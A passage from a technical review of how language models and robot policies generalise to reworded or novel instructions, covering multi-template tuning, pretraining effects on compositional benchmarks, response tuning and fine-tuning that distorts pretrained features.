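The scores don't clearly show that the conflict did harm, either. On both small models, the all-in-one-batch method had slightly higher worst-template scores than one template at a time, and its average scores were at most 0.01 lower. But its best-template scores were lower, at 0.608 compared with 0.634 on the small Llama.

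In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same four models, Sadrieh (2026) tested the idea more directly by removing the conflict during training. One version of the method discards the smallest 20% of each template's gradient values. For each parameter, it then picks the sign with the larger total and averages only the gradients with that sign. If three templates give 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, the ordinary average is 0.2, but the merged value is 0.45.

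In the two small models, merging roughly halved how much the score on a single input varied between templates. This is better evidence that the conflict matters. But merging barely improved the worst templates, and it made the small Llama somewhat less accurate. A model can also become consistent by being wrong every time, as happened on one of six examples that Sadrieh inspected.

The advantage disappeared in the 8-billion-parameter models. Both studies trained these models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA updates for different templates aren't aligned well enough to merge one parameter at a time.

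The thesis looks at single inputs because the phrasing gap misses a lot of the variation, as in the earlier example of the 100 film reviews. Sadrieh measured the hidden part as

1 − (gap between the best and worst template overall) / (average gap on a single input).

It averaged 54%, and exceeded 70% on two difficult tests, ANLI (inference between sentences) and WiC (word meanings in context). Guessing probably accounts for some of this, but the result still means that a developer can't solve the problem by finding one good template for everybody.

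The two studies differ on the best way to mix templates. The paper with Štefánik recommends using one template at a time for the most reliable gains on bad wordings. The thesis used only templates that share the same correct answer. In its results, random shuffling had a higher average score than using one template at a time on three of the four models. The thesis's significance test resamples test examples, so it doesn't measure how much the scores would change if the training were repeated.

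Using several templates matters more than how they are mixed. In the two small models, scores generally rose as Sadrieh increased the number of templates per dataset from one to an average of about six, though each addition helped less. No choice of a single template matched training on all of them, and the best template for one small model was also the best for the other on only about 30% of datasets.

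### Why the added objectives did not carry over

PPCL and CoIN rarely beat the simpler methods, although each reduced the quantity it penalises. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the JS divergence between the small Llama's outputs under different templates, using the first token of the response.

| Training of Llama-3.2-1B | JS divergence, training tasks | JS divergence, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.109 | 0.070 |
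| All shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 |

On new examples of the training tasks, ordinary training on many templates removed most of the divergence, and PPCL removed a little more. On new tasks, PPCL had the highest divergence of the three training methods. The model had learned to be consistent across phrasings only for particular tasks. With PPCL, the larger Llama was more consistent on new tasks than its single-template version, but no more consistent than when it was trained with all templates in one batch.

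CoIN failed in a different way. At the last token of the correct response, where training applies the loss, it separated same-meaning from different-meaning examples far better than any other method. But at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, the small Llama trained with CoIN separated them less well than it did after ordinary training on many templates. The design of the loss may explain this, because paraphrased pairs share a response and contrasting examples have different ones. A model can therefore lower the loss by encoding the response it has just read, which it won't have at test time.

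When Sadrieh moved the loss to the end of the prompt, the vectors there separated very well, but the average score didn't improve on the small Llama and fell by 4.4 points on the small Qwen. Well-separated vectors therefore don't seem to be enough for a model to handle new wordings.

Sadrieh and Štefánik acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. They tuned the learning rate for every model and method, but they tuned PPCL's penalty weight only on the two small models and took CoIN's settings from the original paper. There were also exceptions among the larger models. CoIN had the highest average score on Qwen3-8B, and PPCL had the best average and worst-template accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B when the researchers compared the probabilities of the listed answers.

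The results also don't contradict the original papers, which tested PPCL and CoIN on tasks from training. The soft prompt is harder to explain because it helped on benchmarks separate from its training data. Neither of the newer studies tested it. Its KL penalty was applied to models that were already instruction-tuned, and because their weights were frozen, the models were less able to fit the training tasks. That may be why it carried over better, but the robot study found no measurable benefit from adding a KL penalty to training on paraphrases.

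### Damaged instructions

Rather than paraphrasing instructions, which keeps their meaning, Alajrami and colleagues deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in the instructions of up to 122,806 tuning examples. This helped 7- and 8-billion-parameter models only slightly (see the section on unfamiliar words), and no proportion of damaged instructions was consistently best for them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama benefited a little more, scoring 72.8 on fully corrupted MMLU questions after training on damaged instructions, compared with 71.4 after training on clean ones.

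In one experiment, Alajrami and colleagues put all the words of every tuning instruction in random order. Llama-3.1-8B trained on these instructions scored 58.0 on school maths problems and 62.3 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 56.0 and 60.9 after training on the original instructions. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so, surprisingly, the word order seems to have made no real difference. The researchers suggest that the model could often infer the task from the input.

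That may be a drawback, because when an instruction is missing its key word, the model can reduce its loss only by guessing the task from the input. This is how models come to fall back on a familiar task. None of the benchmarks paired a familiar kind of input with an unexpected task, so they would not have revealed this problem. Misspellings that leave the instruction recognisable are less risky, and they are also the kind of noise that helped Hill's agents.

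### What the methods cost

| Method | Data | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Several templates | About five or six templates per dataset | About five or six times as many updates as one template |
| PPCL | Phrasings that share the same correct answer | As above, plus a comparison of outputs between phrasings |
| CoIN | At least three such phrasings per dataset | As above, plus a comparison of internal vectors |
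| Merged gradients | Several templates per dataset | Memory for a separate gradient per template |
| Soft prompt with KL penalty | About 1,000 examples with GPT-4 paraphrases | 80 GPU-hours for Alpaca-7B, 256 for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 |
| Damaged instructions | No new examples | The same training as on clean instructions, on one GPU |

In Sadrieh's experiments, one multi-template run took six to ten hours, on one H100 GPU for the small models and four for the larger ones. Most developers can afford that, and the trained model costs no more to use. Putting worked examples in the prompt avoids training but makes every request longer. With four examples, the untuned Qwen3-8B averaged 0.660, close to the trained versions. The untuned Llama-3.2-1B averaged only 0.192, far below the 0.479 it reached after training on a single template.

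## What starting from a pretrained language model contributes

Four worked examples can't teach a model much, so if they are enough to bring the untuned Qwen3-8B close to the trained versions, most of what it needs must come from pretraining. Pretrained weights could supply at least three things:

- *Word meanings*, so that a model trained on "mug" can also handle "cup".
- *Habits of combining words*, so that a model that knows "jump" and "walk twice" can work out "jump twice".
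- *A ready mapping from instructions to responses*, which tuning only has to bring out.

The clearest way to measure what pretraining contributes is to train the same model twice on the same data, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. Researchers have done this for the ability to combine words. The evidence on word meanings is less clear, and the evidence on the ready mapping comes from a different kind of experiment.

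### Word meanings

*Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2020) trained a simulated robot arm to open drawers, press buttons and move a block. The arm learned from recordings of people playing freely with it by remote control. Annotators watched short clips from less than 1% of the data and wrote an instruction that would have produced each one. One version of the robot learned language from scratch from these instructions. Another passed each instruction through a pretrained multilingual sentence encoder, whose weights stayed fixed.

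The researchers then replaced words in the test instructions with synonyms absent from training. For example, "drag the block from the shelf" became "retrieve the brick from the cupboard". This gave 14,609 new commands for the same 18 tasks. They also machine-translated the original and synonym commands into 16 languages, which gave about 240,000 more.

| Commands (% success) | Language learned from scratch | Pretrained encoder |
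|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, robot sees camera images | 68.6 | 74.1 |
| Ordinary, robot is given object positions | 88.5 | 90.5 |
| Unseen synonyms | 37.6 | 60.2 |
| 16 other languages | 27.9 | 56.0 |

The pretrained encoder helped by 2 to 6 points on ordinary commands, 23 points on synonyms and 28 points in other languages. The robot without it can't have understood Mandarin, but Lynch and Sermanet explain that it fell back on movements that were common in the play data, which sometimes happened to complete the task. Its 27.9% is therefore probably what a robot can achieve without understanding the command, which would put its 37.6% on synonyms only about 10 points above that level.

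The 14,609 commands are all the possible substitutions in instructions for 18 tasks, so they are less varied than one might expect from their number. The pretrained encoder is also a separate component, so the comparison is not quite between the same model with and without pretraining. But the result agrees with the large gains on synonyms that BERT gave Hill's agents. Lynch and Sermanet stress that their result applies only to new words for known tasks.

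### Two tests of combination

SCAN, a benchmark from 2018, asks a model to translate simple commands into sequences of actions. For example, "turn left after jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP TURN-LEFT. Several versions of the test leave different combinations out of training. In the best-known one, the model sees "jump" only as a command on its own during training, but sees other verbs in longer commands like "walk twice". It must then translate longer commands that contain "jump".

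COGS asks for the meaning of an English sentence as a logical formula. For "Emma liked the hedgehog", the answer is

hedgehog(x₃); like.agent(x₁, Emma) and like.theme(x₁, x₃),

which states that Emma does the liking and that a hedgehog is what she likes. In training, "hedgehog" appears in a single sentence, as the subject. The test puts it in the object position. Other parts of COGS test new sentence structures, such as deeper nesting than any in training.

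In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) trained three architectures on both benchmarks, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on various kinds of data. The table shows the percentage of held-back combinations for which the output was exactly correct. The SCAN column averages seven versions of the test.

| Architecture | Pretraining data | SCAN | COGS |
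|---|---|---|---|
| Marian, 74 million | None | 59.4 | 62.7 |
| | German-to-French translation | 70.6 | 83.4 |
| T5-base, 220 million | None | 43.3 | 32.3 |
| | Mostly English web text | 65.2 | 83.3 |
| | 101 languages, under 5% English | 56.1 | 83.4 |
| | Mostly program code | 66.4 | 82.6 |
| | Protein sequences | 32.5 | 16.1 |
| T5, 3 billion | None | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| | Mostly English web text | 76.3 | 84.1 |
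| | 101 languages, under 5% English | 74.7 | 84.6 |
| | Protein sequences | 28.9 | 0.0 |

Both benchmarks are in English, yet a model pretrained only on German and French gained 21 points on COGS, and one pretrained mostly on code gained 50. An earlier study suggested that pretraining mainly helps a model swap similar words and phrases. Orhan argues that these results cast doubt on that explanation, since a model can hardly learn from German and French which English words are similar.

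The argument works better for COGS than for SCAN. English pretraining greatly helped T5-base on the "jump" version of SCAN, the one test that depends on a single word. The model scored 0% from scratch and 93.6% after English pretraining, but only 9.7% after pretraining on 101 languages and 5.2% after pretraining on code. Other results don't fit this pattern. The German-to-French model reached 62.7% on the same test. BART, which is pretrained on English, scored 0.4% on it in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023). English pretraining also lowered T5-base's score on the version that holds back "turn left", from 67.6% to 55.2%.

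The protein results suggest that pretraining has to be on something at least a little like language. But protein models use different tokens, so Orhan had to give them an English tokeniser and train their token vectors from scratch, which may explain part of their poor results. Protein pretraining also wasn't always harmful, since it raised the 3-billion-parameter T5's score on SCAN from 3.3% to 28.9%. The code model had seen some natural language too, so its success doesn't show that code alone would be enough.

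On COGS, every model pretrained on language or code scored between 82.6% and 84.6%, whatever its size. The same difficulty probably limited them all. In a replication of the T5-base result, the model was correct on 96% of the examples that put a known word in a new position, but on only 83% of the whole test, so at least 13 of the 17 points it lost must have come from new sentence structures. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) likewise describes one COGS task that is easy for models and another on which no current model makes progress. Pretraining seems to help a model put words into familiar structures much more than it helps with unfamiliar structures.

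### New goals in a simulated home

SCAN and COGS test only translation, whereas Li, Puig and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, tested agents that have to act. The agents receive goals such as "put two apples inside the fridge" in VirtualHome, a simulated house. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on 20,000 demonstrations to choose the next action. The test goals included new combinations, such as putting a plate in a fridge when the agent had seen goals with plates and goals with fridges, but never both together.

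| Starting point (% success) | Familiar kinds of goal | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2, fine-tuned | 87.6 | 58.2 |
| Same network from random weights | 90.8 | 47.0 |
| Pretrained GPT-2, weights frozen | 51.2 | 17.0 |

The agent trained from scratch did slightly better than the pretrained one on familiar goals but 11.2 points worse on new combinations, so a test on familiar goals alone would have missed the benefit of pretraining. The paper's headline gain of 43.6% is relative to other kinds of network, so the 11.2-point difference is the better measure of what the pretrained weights add. Those weights were of little use without further training, since freezing them cut success on new combinations to 17%.

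Li and colleagues then tested whether the benefit depended on knowing what the words mean. In one version, they scrambled GPT-2's vocabulary, so that "put one fork on the table" became "brought wise character trees fine yet". In another, they replaced words with numbers and trained new vectors for them. With 500 demonstrations, ordinary English led by about 4 points. With 20,000, the three versions scored 58.2%, 58.8% and 57.8% on new combinations.

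This suggests that GPT-2 mostly contributed a general ability to process sequences. But Li and colleagues did not train the from-scratch network on scrambled words or numbers. Its score might also have changed, so we don't know whether pretraining would still have an 11-point advantage on those inputs.

### Words the model has already met

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) argue in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* that benchmarks like COGS don't fairly test pretrained models. COGS works only if the model has never seen "hedgehog" as the object of a verb, but a model pretrained on a large part of the web has almost certainly read many sentences in which somebody sees, likes or feeds a hedgehog.

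They therefore replaced the controlled words in two ways. First, they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", which the tokeniser splits into familiar pieces, after checking that the strings didn't occur in T5's pretraining data. Second, they added a new token with a new vector for each word. They then fine-tuned the pretrained T5-base until it got every training sentence with these words right. The table gives accuracy on the whole COGS test, then separately for controlled words in positions that the training data covered and in new positions.

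| Controlled word (% correct) | Whole test | Familiar position | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real word | 83 | 97 | 96 |
| Invented string | 64–69 | 70–78 | 74–80 |
| New token, random vector | 32 | 79 | 37 |
| New token, average of existing vectors | 6 | 38 | 7 |

The 83% clearly overstated how well T5 handles unfamiliar words, by 14 to 19 points with invented strings and by 51 points or more with new tokens. The two right-hand columns show that the two replacements lowered accuracy in different ways. With invented strings, T5 did at least as well on words in new positions as on words in familiar ones. The strange word was harder to process everywhere, but T5 could still combine it with the rest of the sentence. With new tokens and random vectors, accuracy fell from 79% in familiar positions to 37% in new ones, so T5 did fail to combine the word with the rest of the sentence. It wasn't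 simply unable to write the new tokens, because about 97% of its outputs contained at least one.

Kim and colleagues then trained a smaller version, T5-small, with new tokens after different amounts of pretraining. It scored 75% without any pretraining and 28% after the full trillion tokens, which they describe as more pretraining making a model worse. The difference between these two extremes is solid, but the trend in between is not very convincing. Accuracy fell to 52% after 50 million tokens, rose to 79% after 100 million, and was 72% after a billion (the overall correlation had p = .07). The fully pretrained model had also been trained on different text. One plausible reason for the drop is that a network trained from scratch learns all its vectors together, so a rare new one is learned in the same way as the rest, while a heavily pretrained network has adapted to the vectors it already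 has.

Li's agents probably coped with new vectors when T5 didn't because they had more practice with them. The agents saw their scrambled words throughout 20,000 demonstrations, whereas T5 saw each new token in only one sentence, repeated hundreds of times. Kim and Linzen found in *COGS* (2020) that raising the number of training sentences per word from 1 to 100 significantly improved accuracy on known words in new positions, though not on new structures.

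Orhan's from-scratch T5-base scored only 32% on COGS, 51 points below the pretrained version. The unpretrained T5-small, a smaller model trained for longer, reached 75%. This suggests that much of the gap Orhan found comes from the difficulty of training a large network on a small dataset. Orhan also observed that bigger models are harder to train from scratch, and cited work in which simple changes to the training settings helped from-scratch models a great deal. Comparing a pretrained and a from-scratch T5-small, both with invented strings, would show how much pretraining contributes, but Kim and colleagues tried the strings only on the pretrained T5-base.

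Sun, Williams and Hupkes repeated the test with invented words on part of SCAN and on GeoQuery, a set of questions about geography written by people. Again, the pretrained models did much worse with invented words, while the models trained from scratch did not. They also compared the rankings of the same six kinds of model on 18 versions of four benchmarks. The rank correlation between versions averaged only 0.22, and even repeated runs on the same version averaged just 0.76. A good score on SCAN or COGS is therefore weak evidence that a model will combine words well elsewhere.

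The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know whether a model has learned a general rule for combining words. It matters less for everyday use, because people mostly type instructions in words the model has read thousands of times, and the earlier exposure helps with those. New product names and recent slang are closer to "bahufowu", so the lower scores are a better guide to how the model will handle them.

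### A mapping that is already there

Even if a pretrained model knows the words and can combine them, it still has to connect a request with a suitable response. Hewitt and colleagues used what they call response tuning, which leaves the instructions *i* out of the tuning data and minimises −log p(*y*) for the responses *y*, instead of the usual −log p(*y* | *i*). These data don't show which response belongs to which instruction, so a network with random weights could learn from them only what responses look like in general. If the tuned model answers the question it is asked, it must have learned the connection in pretraining.

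They tuned two pretrained models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on the 1,030 responses in LIMA, a small instruction-tuning dataset. They also tuned the models on single tasks, including the poems described earlier. The table shows how often each tuned model beat a version tuned on LIMA in the normal way, as judged by another language model. Equally good models would score 50%.

| Training (% of comparisons won) | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
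|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School maths problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Response tuning closed most of the gap. This does not seem to depend on responses that start by repeating the question, which could teach the model to look back at it. Fewer than 10% of LIMA's responses do this, and OLMo's win rate barely changed after Hewitt and colleagues removed most of the repetitions. OLMo is more informative than Llama-2 because its developers did not deliberately put instruction data in its pretraining, while nobody outside Meta can be sure whether Llama-2's pretraining included any.

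*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports similar results, obtained independently with newer models and three datasets. Human judges accepted 84% of the responses from a response-tuned Gemma-2-2B and 90% of those from the 9-billion-parameter version. When judges compared response-tuned and normally tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they called 72–82% of the pairs ties and preferred the normally tuned model in most of the rest. An and colleagues also added refusals to the training responses, again without the requests that had prompted them. The resulting models must have taken the request into account, because they refused unsafe requests nearly as often as normally tuned models did, with no substantial difference in how often they refused harmless ones.

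Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability that a model gives to an instruction's own response with the probability it gives to a response written for a different instruction. The untuned Llama-2-7B gave the right response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because the wrong response is usually about a different subject. But the result fits the idea that the untuned model can already match responses to instructions, and answers badly only because it gives some other continuation, such as a further question, a higher probability than any response.

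If so, a small push should be enough. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand and multiplied their effect into the model's predictions:

p(*w*) ∝ p_base(*w*) × p_rules(*w*),

where *w* is a possible next token. The rules slowly raise the probability of ending the response, penalise repeated tokens, and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. With no training at all, this took Llama-2-7B's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing any one of the rules reduced it to between 10% and 16%. The responses were still not very good, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that only one of the three they print really answers the question well.

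Similarity to the training data probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the single-task results and the evidence that small models fall back on familiar tasks. A model trained only on poems will give you a recipe, yet a sentiment classifier keeps classifying. The model tuned on maths problems used the style of its training data when an instruction closely resembled a maths problem. For most other instructions it gave a general answer, though it often ended with four hash signs and a number, as every maths solution in its training data did. A reversed question about a film review looks almost exactly like the classifier's training examples, so it is much more likely to trigger the trained behaviour. The chess model fell back far more often, responding to almost everything with a chess game, perhaps because chess games begin in so few ways that the model assigned very high probability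 to its first tokens.

The test requests were also mostly common ones, such as requests for explanations, plans and pieces of writing. The web contains many questions on these subjects followed by answers. It contains much less text in which somebody asks for a wrong answer and gets one. The small Qwen3.5 models rarely gave a wrong answer when asked for one, even though they had full instruction tuning. The mapping from requests to responses that a model learns in pretraining may cover ordinary requests well and odd ones hardly at all.

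### Can tuning go beyond it?

If the mapping comes from pretraining, tuning might be unable to teach a model tasks that pretraining didn't prepare it for. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested this mainly on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and also on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models. They tuned each model on up to 37 tasks written as instructions, then compared the tuned model, given only an instruction, with the untuned model, given worked examples in the prompt. They counted a task as solved if the model scored clearly better than guessing.

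The tuned and untuned models' scores had a statistically significant positive correlation across tasks. The scores were closest on BIG-bench tasks that were unlike anything in the tuning data, where the tuned models solved only what the untuned models could also solve from examples. Both kinds of model also got worse in similar ways when the researchers made the prompts more complicated, translated them into Scottish Gaelic, or replaced informative labels like "Premise" with "Input 1".

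Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what a tuned model can do, and that the tuning tasks also have some influence. Their evidence is consistent with this, but a correlation is weak evidence for it. Hard tasks are hard for most models, so the scores of two unrelated models would probably correlate too. The comparison on unfamiliar tasks is more direct, but it includes only a handful of tasks. The researchers also did not check whether the test tasks were in the pretraining data.

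The study covers only training in which models imitate correct answers to a few dozen tasks. Its results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning or much larger and more varied datasets. Tuning can still be useful even with a limit of this kind, because it can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Llama-2-7B, for example, learned to shift letters and replace words together.

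### A home-made GPT-2

Pretrained models of the same size can also differ in how good a starting point they are for fine-tuning. Thomas gives a small example in the blog post *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026), which reports one person's experiment. Thomas had trained 14 models with roughly the design of GPT-2 small, most of them on about 3.2 billion tokens of web text. Each had about 163 million parameters, compared with about 124 million in OpenAI's own GPT-2 small. Thomas fine-tuned every model on Alpaca's instruction data until it began to overfit, then had GPT-5.5 score its answers to unseen instructions out of 100.

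| Model | Loss on web text (lower is better) | Passes through the instruction data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 3.50 | 2 | 26.7 |
| Home-trained, highest score | 3.67 | 7 | 20.7 |
| Home-trained, lowest loss | 3.42 | 4 | 19.3 |
| Home-trained, third-lowest loss | 3.48 | 4 | 12.9 |

Three of the home-trained models predicted web text better than OpenAI's model but followed instructions worse. Across the 14 home-trained models, the rank correlation between loss and instruction-following score is about zero. The gap between OpenAI's model and the best home-trained one persisted when Thomas repeated the marking, but the order of the home-trained models was less stable, so small differences between their scores mean little.

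Thomas suspects that OpenAI trained on much more data, possibly in several passes, and that the quality of the text may matter too. Two models trained on selected educational web pages had the worst losses but scored 18.7 and 16.7, better than most of the others. The loss test used general web text, which put them at a disadvantage. Pretraining loss may therefore not predict which small model will follow instructions best, so a developer choosing one to tune should compare candidates after a short trial of instruction tuning.

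## How fine-tuning can erode the pretrained advantage

Fine-tuning can damage even a good pretrained model. Sun and colleagues, for example, made Flan-T5 worse at following new instructions by training all of its weights on a small set of paraphrases. The risk may be greater when a developer attaches a new part with random weights, such as a module that controls a robot arm, and trains it together with the pretrained network on narrow data.

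### How a new part distorts old features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) give the general account in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They divide a network into a pretrained feature extractor, which turns the input into numbers called features, and a new head, which turns the features into an answer. Linear probing trains only the head, while full fine-tuning trains both parts.

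A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The model computes

v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

where b₁ and b₂ belong to the feature extractor and v is the head. Pretraining has already set b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is perfect, and v starts at 0. In the tuning data, x₂ is always zero.

Linear probing raises v to 1, which makes the model correct on every input, including those with a non-zero x₂. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until v × b₁ = 1. With very small steps, it ends at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27, while b₂ stays at 1 because it never affects the training loss. The model now gets every training example right, but if x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. Stopping early wouldn't help, since v is never closer to 1 than it is at the end. Linear probing before full fine-tuning would prevent this error, because full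 fine-tuning would then start with no error and leave the features unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, in linear networks, if the pretrained features are good and the test inputs vary in ways the training inputs don't, the error of full fine-tuning on the test inputs stays above a fixed positive level throughout training. They then tried the idea on image classifiers, for example by training on sketches and testing on photographs.

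| Training method (average % correct) | Images like the training data | Ten shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning trailed probing by 7 points on shifted images, mostly because of three of the ten test sets, where probing led by 18 to 24 points. On the two test sets that closely resembled the training data, full fine-tuning did better. Choosing the best stopping point for full fine-tuning using the shifted images themselves still left it about 6 points behind.

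The evidence for the mechanism matches the theory only loosely. On one dataset, full fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images only 13% more than those of shifted images, whereas in the linear example the unseen part doesn't change at all. But probing before fine-tuning made both changes nearly 20 times smaller and gave the best average accuracy.

The same argument may apply to instructions if x₂ stands for words or combinations missing from the tuning data, but these experiments contain no instructions. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extends the theory to language models used as classifiers. It finds that probing first also makes the head's weights larger, which further reduces how much the features change.

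### When freezing helps and when it hurts

The simplest way to protect pretrained weights is to freeze them, but two of the agent studies described earlier give conflicting evidence on whether this helps. Hill and colleagues froze BERT because they expected that the many updates needed to learn to move objects (they trained for 30 million episodes) would overfit it to the template commands. They report no fine-tuned version for comparison. In their object-finding task, adding a trainable attention layer on top of the frozen BERT lowered accuracy on synonyms from 0.77 to 0.70, which is some indirect support for freezing.

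Li and colleagues compared agents built on frozen and fine-tuned GPT-2, and the frozen one did worse on both familiar goals and new combinations. When the goals became unfamiliar, the frozen agent kept a third of the success it had on familiar goals, while the fine-tuned agent kept two-thirds.

The frozen BERT only had to encode an English sentence, which it could already do, while trainable parts handled vision, memory and movement. The frozen GPT-2 had to combine the goal with a list of visible objects, their coordinates and the agent's past actions, and pretraining had hardly prepared it for that.

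The tests also differ, which makes the two results compatible. Hill and colleagues changed the words, so it helped to preserve BERT's knowledge of synonyms. Li and colleagues kept the templates and recombined familiar words, which tests an ability that freezing was less likely to preserve. Together, the results suggest freezing a component only if the task it was pretrained on is close to its new one.

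Recent robot models fit this reading. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that freezing a pretrained image encoder lowered success on LIBERO, the tabletop benchmark, from 97.0% to 77.2%. An encoder trained from random weights scored 78.1%, so pretraining gave no benefit without adaptation. These results cover only familiar tasks. ParaVLA, a policy that *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests on unseen paraphrases, freezes its language encoder but trains the last four blocks of its image encoder.

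### One instruction for hundreds of frames

Many current robot models attach an action module with random weights to a pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone. This is close to the situation Kumar and colleagues describe, and the robot data make the problem worse. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that a demonstration with 200 frames supplies 200 pairs of image and movement but only one instruction. The training data therefore vary far more in what the robot sees and does than in what people ask for, which favours visual shortcuts that lead robots to ignore instructions.

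The information-theoretic bound used earlier depends on whether the instruction can be inferred from the image, and in most robot datasets it largely can. The number of frames isn't quite the right measure, because neighbouring frames look alike.

Their method, BayesVLA, splits the policy using Bayes' rule. With *x* for the image, *i* for the instruction and *y* for the movement,

p(*y* | *i*, *x*) ∝ p(*y* | *x*) × p(*i* | *x*, *y*).

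The first factor covers the movements that make sense in the scene, and the second measures how well each one fits the instruction. BayesVLA learns the first factor without any language, then trains the second to choose among the proposed movements. For picking things up, an existing grasping model proposes the grasps.

Once the first stage has learned everything the image can predict, only the instruction can lower the loss further. This is a good reason to train in two stages, but it doesn't increase how much the instruction can lower the loss. That reduction is still tiny if the image nearly determines the instruction.

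### Training the action module first

An earlier remedy is knowledge insulation, which stops the action module's gradients from reaching the backbone. According to *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), this makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions through its own language outputs. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead give the action module a better starting point.

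APT uses a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL backbone and an action module of about 100 million parameters. The first stage freezes the backbone and trains half of the module's 20 layers to predict movements from images alone. The second stage inserts the other ten layers between the trained ones and adds the instruction as input. Learned gates control how much each backbone layer contributes, so the new information doesn't abruptly overwrite what the module has learned.

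Four versions were compared in a simulated pick-and-place task with randomly varied instructions and layouts. The last row shows π0.5, a larger robot model that uses knowledge insulation and also trains on general image-and-text data.

| Training (% success) | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random action module, backbone trained | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
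| Random action module, backbone insulated | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Pretrained action module, backbone insulated | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| Pretrained action module, backbone trained | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |
| π0.5 | 84 | 70 | 86 | 50 |

Pretraining the action module helped in every case, by 22 to 24 points with unseen objects and surroundings but by only 6 to 10 points with seen objects. With a pretrained module, training the backbone did little or no harm and improved success on unseen objects by 10 points. Probing before full fine-tuning has a similar benefit, although APT's first stage leaves out language.

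Insulation alone did badly on unseen containers, but this wasn't a fair test of the original method because the backbone got no other training, which the insulation paper warns against. Unfamiliar objects are also harder to recognise and grasp, so some of APT's gain may come from better movement rather than better use of language.

APT and π0.5 both score about 96% on ordinary LIBERO tasks, but the models differ more clearly on LIBERO-PRO, where copying the training movements fails. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, π0.5 succeeded about 1% of the time, LangForce (the method from Lian and colleagues) 21%, and APT with a trained backbone 28%.

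With real robots, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 pick-and-place trials with unseen objects, and π0.5 in 36. With seen objects, APT succeeded in 29 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 27. The models differ in their backbones and training data, so these trials don't isolate the effect of the two stages.

In a further test, the researchers changed the verbs and nouns in commands about familiar objects, and neither model performed much worse. But when they put two tasks into one command, π0.5 nearly always failed, often by continuing with the first task, while APT still did well. Any damage in π0.5 therefore shows up more with new objects and combinations than with simple rewording.

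### Writing movements as text

*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLM2VLA, a model that writes each movement as ordinary text instead of using an added action module. For example, it can write an instruction to move forward by 4.2 centimetres. It first names a subtask, then describes a rough direction, and finally writes the numbers. The starting model is Gemma-3-12B, which is slightly above the size limit for a small model.

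Because this output already resembles the pretraining text, Hancock and colleagues argue that small changes to the weights are enough. They train only with low-rank updates (LoRA). For a weight matrix W, LoRA computes

W + PQ,

where W stays fixed and P and Q are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With P and Q only 16 numbers wide, LoRA trains about 131,000.

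VLM2VLA kept over 85% of the original model's performance on questions about images. On TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, its score fell only from 68.9 to 64.9. OpenVLA, an earlier robot model, scored 0 on the same test, while the model it came from scored 42.5. OpenVLA also scored 0 on some multiple-choice tests, where guessing would do better, so it had probably stopped answering in a usable form, and its scores don't measure how much knowledge it lost.

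In more than 800 real-robot trials across all the models, OpenVLA was best at simple, familiar tasks, but VLM2VLA did much better when asked in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi to pick up a carrot. VLM2VLA also succeeded in 60% of trials when told to pick up the item above Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who did not appear in the robot data.

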